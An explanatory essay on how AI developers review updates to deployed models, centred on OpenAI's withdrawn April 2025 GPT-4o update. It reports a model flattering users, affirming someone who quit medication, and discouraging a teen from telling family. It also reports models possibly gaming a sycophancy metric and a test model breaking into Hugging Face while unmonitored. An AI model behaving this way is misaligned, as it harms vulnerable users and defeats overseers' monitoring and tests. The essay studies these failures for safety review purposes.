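# Risk review of updates to AI models already in use

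## What changes after a model is released, and what a review consists of

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product built around a language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Most of the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the company sets during training. The rest depends on the instructions, filters and software around them. Companies keep changing all of these long after release, and every such change is an update, whatever the company calls it.

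In a flagship release, the company announces a newly named model as a major advance and usually publishes a system card, which is a public report on the model's safety testing. The model first goes through a risk review, which consists of the tests, expert judgments and approval required before users can use a new version. Updates may get the same review, a shorter one or none. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users, even though the update had gone through a review.

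Each developer has rules, written or not, for which changes count as launches and must pass a review first. Which changes those rules cover matters because updates are so frequent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log, contain eleven entries for the eight weeks from 22 January to 18 March 2026. Some entries introduce or retire models, while others concern ChatGPT's tone or how long a model works before it answers.

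### The kinds of change

The table starts with a completely new set of weights and ends with additions that do not change the weights. The last column gives an effect that someone using a chatbot for cooking might notice.

| Change | What the developer does | What a home cook might notice |
|---|---|---|
| New pre-trained model | Trains new weights from scratch on a vast body of text (pre-training) | Better menus all round, and some new mistakes |
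| New post-training | Adjusts existing weights with example answers and reward signals | Praise for every dish, including the bad ones |
| Distillation or compression | Trains a small model to imitate a large one, or stores the weights less precisely, to save money | Fast answers that more often botch the conversion from cups to grams |
| System prompt edit | Rewrites the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Recipes that shrink to a few lines |
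| Router change | Alters the software that picks which model answers a message | A slower, more careful answer about a nut allergy |
| Safety filter change | Alters the separate programs that check messages and answers and stop some of them | A refusal to discuss curing meat with nitrite |
| Serving change | Alters the software or settings that run the model on the company's computers | A stray foreign word in the list of ingredients |
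| New feature | Adds a memory of past conversations, or tools such as web search | A menu that allows for a vegetarian son she mentioned last month |

OpenAI has used post-training for the regular personality updates in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a pre-trained model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model responds to a prompt, OpenAI rates the responses with reward signals (is the answer correct, is it safe, do users like it), and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. The choice of signals and how heavily each one counts shape the resulting behaviour. In the year after GPT-4o reached ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates of this sort. These often combined many smaller adjustments that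 staff had tested separately.

A model's name does not reliably show which of these changes has taken place. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, had a new name but the same underlying model as o3, and OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card for the safety details. In August 2026, ChatGPT users received a new snapshot (developers' term for a fixed version of a model's weights) of GPT-5.6 Sol under its old name, while people using Codex, OpenAI's coding product, still had the July snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month.

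Users can also be switched to a different model without choosing it. In March 2026 OpenAI made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying customers who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and left the mini model out of the menu. Several kinds of change can also happen together. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to signs of distress, and that its router would now send sensitive parts of many conversations to that model instead of to slower reasoning models.

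The table does not rank changes by danger. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to the system card of its GPT-6 Astra model to cover "dots", always-on agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) that run on Astra. The product needed no new model, but an always-on agent can do harm that a chat window cannot. Serving changes are also low in the table, and they can alter answers unintentionally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that a faulty server configuration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

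### The parts of a review

Most of the routine work is automated testing. Testers run fixed sets of prompts through the new version and score the responses. OpenAI uses some sets to judge usefulness in mathematics, coding and conversation, and others to measure how often the model stays within the company's safety policies. A score is hard to interpret on its own, so testers compare it with the score of an earlier version, called the baseline. For its main safety comparisons in August 2026, OpenAI used the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT users were about to lose, rather than the July model that shared the new one's name. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what will change for users.

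OpenAI runs these safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, to see whether the model's own behaviour is good enough. The tests are therefore suited to reviewing a change to the weights, but loosening a filter would not change the scores.

Expert testing is less formal. Experienced staff spend hours with the new version and report how it behaves, which OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks". This is useful for catching faults that nobody has written a test for, but the testers' impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores.

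In attack testing, or red teaming, people from inside and outside the developer deliberately try to make the model do harm or evade its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI described red teaming as a step for frontier models (the most capable ones) and for models that introduce risky new kinds of product. A routine personality update did not automatically qualify for it.

The developer then runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Anthropic also sends changes to small "canary" groups first, according to its postmortem. Because such a trial is also a release to the people in it, OpenAI runs its safety checks beforehand. A rule that requires a finished review "before users meet the change" needs to specify whether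 people in the trial count as users.

Finally, someone approves the release. For the most serious risks, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Monitoring continues after release and sometimes works quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. Monitoring can catch problems that a review misses, but it can't replace the review, because users had already used the snapshot by the time it was withdrawn.

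### Which parts can stop a release

A blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops the release. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that its blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also measured deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but mainly to track progress over time. Expert impressions and user trials informed the release decision, but a poor result did not automatically stop the release. OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems, including problems of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment and the user trial looked good.

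The rule for catastrophic risks is firmer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a covered model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. This rule still depends on judgment, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable from all the evidence rather than a single score.

OpenAI released the August 2026 update despite a bad test result. In long conversations where simulated users tried to draw out harmful answers, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its baseline on self-harm. OpenAI reported that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers on the subject, and it promised to investigate the discrepancy. The decision to release may well have been right, since OpenAI builds these conversations to be much harder than ordinary use. But someone who knew only that the review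 was complete would not have known that the test had found a decline.

### Coverage of changes and coverage of risks

The complaint that a company "didn't check" an update can mean that it did not review the update at all, or that its review did not test for a relevant kind of harm. The first is a gap in change coverage, the share of all changes that the company reviews. The second is a gap in risk coverage, the share of relevant kinds of harm that a review tests for. A company can review every change and still miss a kind of harm, just as a city can inspect every restaurant but fail to protect diners with peanut allergies because its inspectors check only the refrigerators.

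The GPT-4o update is an example of low risk coverage. OpenAI reviewed it, but none of the tests in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. Repeating the same review would have left the same gap. Anthropic had a smaller version of the problem with Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added to the system prompt after several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Developers therefore need better tests when risk coverage is low, and a better rule about which changes go to review when change coverage is low.

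The range of risks that a review covers can grow. With an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI created new test sets, and in the system card addendum for GPT-5.1 it confirmed that its standard review before deployment now includes mental health. Coverage is hard to express as a share, because someone must first list the relevant harms, and a review could cover everything on one list but little of another. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. There, OpenAI focuses on severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Unhealthy attachment to a chatbot has no obvious place on that list, although OpenAI does test for it under a different heading.

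### Reviewed is not the same as announced

A silent change is an update that the developer does not tell users about, even though it may have reviewed the update thoroughly. OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update but chose not to announce it proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. Announcing an update is useful even when the update is safe. OpenAI tells its customers in *What to expect when models change* that even subtle differences in how a model responds may affect their work.

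Developers may also publish evidence about an update after releasing it. OpenAI announced its update to GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025, the day the rollout began. It later published safety scores comparing the update with the 15 August version, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The date of a report therefore does not show when the developer finished its tests. Some changes are unintentional, which makes it very unlikely that they were reviewed separately. On 10 January 2026, while shortening the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings, OpenAI unintentionally shortened a third. It explained the mistake on 4 February, when it restored the setting.

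Reports on small updates have since become easier to find. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026. Such a document is good evidence that the company tested the update, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it did not. An outsider who counts system cards is therefore counting published reports, and may miss updates that were tested without one.

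### The indicator as a fraction

A review-completion indicator measures how reliably a developer finishes its reviews in time. It is the share of launches in a given period for which the developer finished the required review before release. This share is easy to calculate, but it is harder to define a launch, and that definition determines what counts in the denominator.

The share of changes a company reviews depends on which changes count. If only flagship releases count, the total is a handful of models a year that any serious developer reviews anyway, and the company can report 100% while dozens of changes to tone, routing and filters go uncounted. If every edit counts, a corrected comma in a system prompt weighs as much as a new model, and the company must either report a low share or make its reviews so quick that completing one means little. Most workable definitions will fall between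 these extremes and include a materiality test, which is a rule for when a change is big enough to need a new review. Building permits work similarly, since knocking down a wall requires one but repainting it doesn't. A short first check, called screening, applies the rule and sends each change to full review, light review or none.

Whoever applies that rule can also influence the figure. If a company relabels an unreviewed launch as a minor improvement, the launch drops out of the denominator and the percentage rises without any additional review. Accidental changes, like the one to ChatGPT's thinking time, are left out of the denominator unless someone adds them later. The fraction measures only change coverage, so the GPT-4o update, if it counted as a launch, would count as a successfully completed review.

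## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what was reviewed and what was missed

In April 2025 GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The version OpenAI released that month lasted five days. Much of the public information about it comes from OpenAI, which published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison, who had called the first post thin, compared the second to the post-mortem that engineers write after an outage. That November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, added an inside view based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

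### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its release notes described better judgment about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". He also admitted that the model still "glazes too much" (slang for flattering excessively) and promised a fix, as The Decoder reported.

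Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more worrying examples. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These are users' own reports, but OpenAI described an equally broad fault on 2 May, writing that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

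OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). Most users therefore had the flattering version for about four days, with a corrective prompt for the last day or so.

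The prompt edit was fast, but it probably could not have removed the flattery completely. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that flattery learned in training is embedded in the weights, so an instruction can't simply switch it off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

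OpenAI replaced the withdrawn update, which staff called HH, with its late-March predecessor, GG, which had problems of its own. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. While users were complaining about HH, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In its first post, the company called the restored version "more balanced", which was probably true compared with HH. But if OpenAI used GG as the baseline for its next update, it would measure only the flattery that the update added, and the flattery already in GG would look normal.

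### How separate improvements produced flattery

The April update combined several candidate improvements, including changes meant to help the model make better use of user feedback and memory and learn from fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

One of the changes added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data then probably made the sycophancy worse.

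As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the model could write a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted sum of the two scores.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Total for frank answer | Total for flattering answer |
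|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Suppose two proposed changes each take 20 percentage points from the primary signal. An engineer who starts from the top row and tests either change alone finds that the frank answer still wins, but with both changes the flattering answer wins easily. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and the effects of memory and fresher data are unlikely to be this tidy, but the example shows why changes that seem harmless when tested separately may not be harmless together.

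The thumbs signal also misses long-term outcomes. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant can press thumbs-up within seconds, but the signal doesn't capture it if the business fails a year later.

Employees gave slightly different explanations. Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for the model's behaviour, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. These accounts are compatible, since a bad instruction can make a badly trained model worse. But OpenAI fully rolled back the update even after correcting the system message, which suggests that the training was the larger problem. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy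 in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its parts, but the tests did not measure flattery.

### What each step of the review found

Engineers had made many versions of the update, with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI narrowed these to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back daily when using it, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

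| Step | Result for the April update | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts) for skill and behaviour | Generally good | Informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations | No failure reported | Blocking, but mostly for direct harm by malicious users |
| Expert testing | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Informed the decision |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | Informed the decision, and in the end settled it |
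| Sycophancy evaluation | No such test in the deployment process | None |

The A/B test is weaker evidence than it looks, even though real people were comparing real answers. OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the measures it used in user trials. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in such a trial because it flatters. Picking the most popular of several candidates makes this worse, since the most flattering candidate has an advantage.

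A trial like this can also miss harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial of 100,000, that would be about 70 people. Even if the new version seriously harmed all of them, the average rating would hardly change, and some might give it a thumbs-up.

The safety evaluations mostly covered users who wanted help hurting someone else, but with HH the person at risk was usually the user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health, but it has not published HH's results. Even a model that answers medical questions correctly can congratulate someone who says they have quit their medication. OpenAI's account mentions no red teaming of this update and no tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

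Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off because it tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel about sycophancy. If that is right, the testers had identified the fault fairly precisely before the release, and OpenAI's public description of their doubts was too mild. In both accounts, the testers had doubts and the company overruled them.

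OpenAI had good reason to have a sycophancy test by April 2025. A researcher had named the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section on sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted. OpenAI was studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of its deployment process.

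Monitoring after the release had a similar gap. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. HH was so obviously flattering that people posted examples for fun, which must have helped expose the problem. A version that flattered only lonely or delusional users might have stayed in use much longer.

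### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI described the decision as a choice between good scores and the subjective doubts of a few experts. It released the update because users who had tried it responded well, and later admitted that releasing it was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's choice to release the update despite testers' doubts was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Nobody can tell from a feeling that a model is "slightly off" how serious the problem is or how to fix it. A company that held back every update somebody disliked would release very few. Experienced testers may have the same feeling about many versions that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not published how often their doubts prove right.

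The case against the decision is stronger. OpenAI used expert testers to catch problems that its automated evaluations and user trials might miss. If it overrules the testers whenever those evaluations and trials look good, the testers can't do that job. Willison thought overruling them was the biggest mistake of the episode, and I see little in OpenAI's account to contradict him.

Commercial pressure may have made the numbers more persuasive. The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that the product is useful, but people may also return to a model because it always agrees with them. Georgetown Law points to other pressures, including departures from OpenAI's safety teams over the previous year and press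 reports of less time for safety testing. This background is relevant, but the brief does not show that any of these pressures changed the decision about HH.

In its two posts, OpenAI did not name the person who approved the release. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed this among its open questions, along with the scores the update received and the threshold it had to meet.

### What kind of failure it was

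OpenAI did review HH, so a rule requiring a review of every update would not have stopped it. The main failure was that the review had no test for a harm OpenAI had already warned against in its own rules. OpenAI also gave too little weight to the people who noticed the harm without a test.

These two failures need different remedies. If OpenAI had run a sycophancy test in April but treated it as it then treated deception tests, mainly as a way to track progress, it might have set aside a bad score in favor of the A/B test results, just as it set aside the experts' concerns. Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) raises a further doubt by asking what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A weak test might have passed HH and made everyone more confident.

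The full review for a flagship release might not have caught the problem either. It would have added tests for catastrophic misuse, which have little to do with flattery, and red teaming, which might have helped. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was a flagship with a long system card, but OpenAI had no dedicated tests for emotional reliance or for answers to users with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI built those tests for an update in October and then ran them on the August version too. It reported that, on deliberately difficult conversations, the August version's share of acceptable answers was 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, compared with 0.976 and 0.926 for the October update.

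Separately, OpenAI failed to announce the change properly. It published a short entry in its release notes, and Altman posted about the update, but the company conceded that the notes contained too little information. OpenAI did not measure flattery, so it could not warn users that flattery had increased. The company had a similar difficulty in August 2024, when it told users about another GPT-4o update without explaining how the answers would differ, because measuring and describing changes in behaviour was still a research problem.

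A better announcement could have given users a reason to suspect the chatbot when it suddenly called them a genius, though it would not have made HH safe. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI told users, after the rollback, that their conversations might have raised safety concerns. OpenAI's posts and release notes are public, but many people who use ChatGPT for personal advice will not have read them.

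#### Is there such a thing as a small launch?

OpenAI's conclusion that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" is false if taken literally. On 12 May 2025, ten days after publishing it, the company made a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image generator when users asked for a picture.

HH is also a poor example of a small change that had large unintended effects, because it involved new post-training and a new reward signal. It seemed small only because OpenAI wrongly expected users to notice little. The o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 is a better example, since the company had meant it to improve the length of answers.

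Both cases show that a developer can misjudge what a change will do, but not how often this happens. OpenAI's release notes from July 2024 to August 2026 record only these two withdrawals. The number of faulty updates is probably higher, since developers do not withdraw updates for faults that nobody has noticed. From its slogan, OpenAI drew the modest conclusion that it would try to tell users about subtle changes that could meaningfully affect them.

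### What happened to the promised remedies

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in the two posts. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. More evidence has appeared since, mostly from OpenAI.

OpenAI's most important promise was to let behaviour problems block a launch. There is no public evidence that it has blocked an update because of the model's personality. The release notes up to August 2026 mention no such case, but they would not normally include an update that never shipped.

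In May 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a decline on the test for emotional reliance that was not statistically significant. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable answers in its trial with users, so it released the model and promised to investigate why the test and the trial disagreed. It did much the same with the worse self-harm result of August 2026. This is an improvement on April 2025, because staff were checking the trial for bad answers as well as for satisfied users. But in both cases OpenAI relied on a reassuring trial with users to release a model when a harder test had called the release into question.

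OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to communicate better. Its release notes now cover quite minor changes of tone, such as a March 2026 reduction in teasers like "You'll never believe…". The company has also published safety results for several updates that were not flagship releases, including one in October 2025 and the August 2026 update covered by OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Its index of safety documents lists more from October 2026, including one for an update to the newer models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

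OpenAI deployed the faulty o4-mini snapshot without an entry in the release notes, so readers learned of it only when the company withdrew it. OpenAI also did not explain the January 2026 cuts to thinking time, whether deliberate or accidental, in the notes until February.

OpenAI had also promised to list the known limitations of each update. It did so in June 2025 for a new version of ChatGPT's voice, which occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements or background music, but the entries on tone and style from January to March 2026 describe only improvements. A warning about a change in personality would be more useful to people than another assurance that the model is now more natural.

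The evidence on the other promises is uneven.

| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| A trial phase before launch for users who volunteer, in some cases | None in the release notes to August 2026 |
| More weight for expert testers in the final decision | None public |
| Feedback that gives more weight to long-term satisfaction | No published account of the new weighting |
| Training and system prompts that discourage sycophancy | OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o's prompt after the rollback and trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score |
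| A choice of personalities | ChatGPT offers several, with controls for warmth and emoji |
| Broader public input into default behaviour | OpenAI used public input in its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec |

Offering a choice of personalities does not necessarily reduce flattery, because some users will choose a flattering one. Many users disliked GPT-5 at launch because they found it colder than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Six months after HH's review, OpenAI still faced the temptation that had helped HH pass, though this doesn't show that it abandoned its promise about long-term satisfaction.

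### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI's best evidence that it fixed the problem is the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. The company tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a flattering answer, with lower scores being better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, compared with 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced it, and 0.040 for the slower gpt-5-thinking. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

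These improvements are large, and they are more believable because the two kinds of measurement agree. However, OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models with a sycophancy score as a reward signal. If the test used a similar scoring method, the models may have learned partly to score well without becoming less sycophantic. This problem affects the trial with real users less than the fixed test, but OpenAI called the trial's results preliminary.

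The comparison also leaves out HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April. OpenAI used the version that was current in August and has not published a score for HH, so it is impossible to say how much worse HH was than GG or whether the new test would have caught it.

Later results from OpenAI are harder to compare. The safety section of the GPT-5.5 Instant card covers mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm but gives no score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but without a published series of scores, outsiders can't tell whether sycophancy has risen again since GPT-5.

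Outside researchers have looked at related behaviour. In October 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found the new model better at detecting mental health problems, but still poor at recognising harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found significant improvement in simulated crises, but less satisfactory answers to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

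The most detailed independent test covers long conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user who pushes for a particular answer over five messages. In one scenario, the user is anxious about a performance review and wants help to justify manipulating test data. Another model reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 4, where 1 is a pass. Any higher score is a failure, whether for a single flattering clause or for persistent agreement with a false claim.

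The eight models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, failed 27.4%, close to the lowest rate. About a third of all failures were severe. Pulipaka and colleagues built the scenarios to be difficult and favoured ones that another model had already failed, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. They also did not test GPT-4o, so the figures can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since 2025.

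In 94% of the failures the judging model cited, the problem appeared after the tested model's first reply, so a test with one question and one scored answer would have missed nearly all of them. The most common fault was abandoning a sound position because the user insisted without offering new evidence.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first. Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, which tested whether the model acknowledged a user's feelings properly, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% as it began to ignore users' distress. A more careful prompt, which asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. A developer that adds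 a test for flattery should probably add one for coldness too, or its next update may make the model too cold.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (October 2026), a smaller comparison of ten models, also suggests that OpenAI is no longer an outlier. GPT-5.4 had low to moderate scores, well below the most flattering models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest. Many of the models flattered more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise found the most failures in conversations about family and friends. A review that relied on questions about science or coding would therefore test the topics on which models flatter least.

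### Reported harm and the lawsuits

The effect of sycophancy on people is much harder to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and the reporters do not tie them specifically to the few days when HH was in use.

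By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed one of them that August. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the release of HH. According to the reporters, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but the claim that it is legally responsible for a death remains an allegation unless a court upholds it.

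If GPT-4o was already harming vulnerable people in March, OpenAI's rollback to GG removed the most conspicuous flattery but left an older problem in place for months. There is no public evidence yet that establishes what the company knew about GG when it chose to restore it, or who approved HH over the testers' doubts. The lawsuits may eventually make public internal documents that could answer both questions.

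## When a company's safety framework treats an update as a new model

On 15 April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out HH, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In it the company sets out how it tests for dangers much larger than flattery, such as help with biological weapons, and which updates need those tests. Other large developers have similar documents. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they commonly fix when and how often a developer must evaluate its models. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

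These frameworks use capability thresholds. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether the model has it, and adds protections if it does. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat, and it then needs strong protections before release. Critical is for unprecedented dangers, and a model at that level needs protections during development.

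Under such a framework, an update is material if it may have pushed the model past a capability threshold since the last full assessment. This test covers what the model can do, but the problem with HH was how the model behaved toward people.

### OpenAI's rule for incremental updates

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. (A safeguards report is the company's written account of its protections and how well they work.) OpenAI gives four examples:

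- every frontier model that it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including some that only its own staff use
- significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as publishing the weights, that make the old reports inapplicable
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Most routine updates could qualify only under the last of these, and a footnote makes even that less likely. Models that OpenAI has fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from a model below the High level "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The footnote concerns only protections, so it does not strictly exempt these models from testing. But a company has little reason to start a formal assessment if it expects to need no new protections.

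The rule is also circular. OpenAI's framework requires tests only for "every covered model", and an incremental update is covered if its capability has unexpectedly increased. But OpenAI can discover such an increase only by testing the update.

In practice, OpenAI staff can judge in advance whether an update has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, for example from the amount and kind of training. The mathematics and coding scores they already collect would often show a jump in capability. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, but someone must first notice that the case is unclear.

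A better reply is that the tests are now easy enough to run on every update. OpenAI has built automated "scalable evaluations", each with a preset score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. Experts then do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right thing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. If staff run the automated tests on every new snapshot, they will find the unexpected jumps and avoid the circularity.

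OpenAI may well run its automated tests, which the framework calls scalable evaluations, on every new set of weights. But the framework requires them only for covered models, so outsiders can hold OpenAI only to that narrower promise. A small amendment would fix this by requiring OpenAI to run the tests on every new set of weights and use the results to decide whether the full process applies.

The same document also contains a rule with no materiality test. OpenAI's security controls for High models include a formal process to ensure that staff authorise, document, test and approve "all modifications to systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deploying them. This rule protects the company's computers and the weights stored on them, but OpenAI made no equally broad promise about changes to a model's behaviour.

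In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This monitoring failure happened during development and did not involve an update to a public product. But an update rule that relies on staff to expect a jump in capability also depends on a forecast, and it can miss the unexpected jumps, which are the most dangerous.

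### How Anthropic, Google and Meta decide

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a more mechanical rule. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. A model qualified after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out its capabilities.

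Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and its new methods get twice as much from each unit, effective compute quadruples. This measure is useful for big training runs, but it can miss improvements that need less computing power. OpenAI explains in its framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

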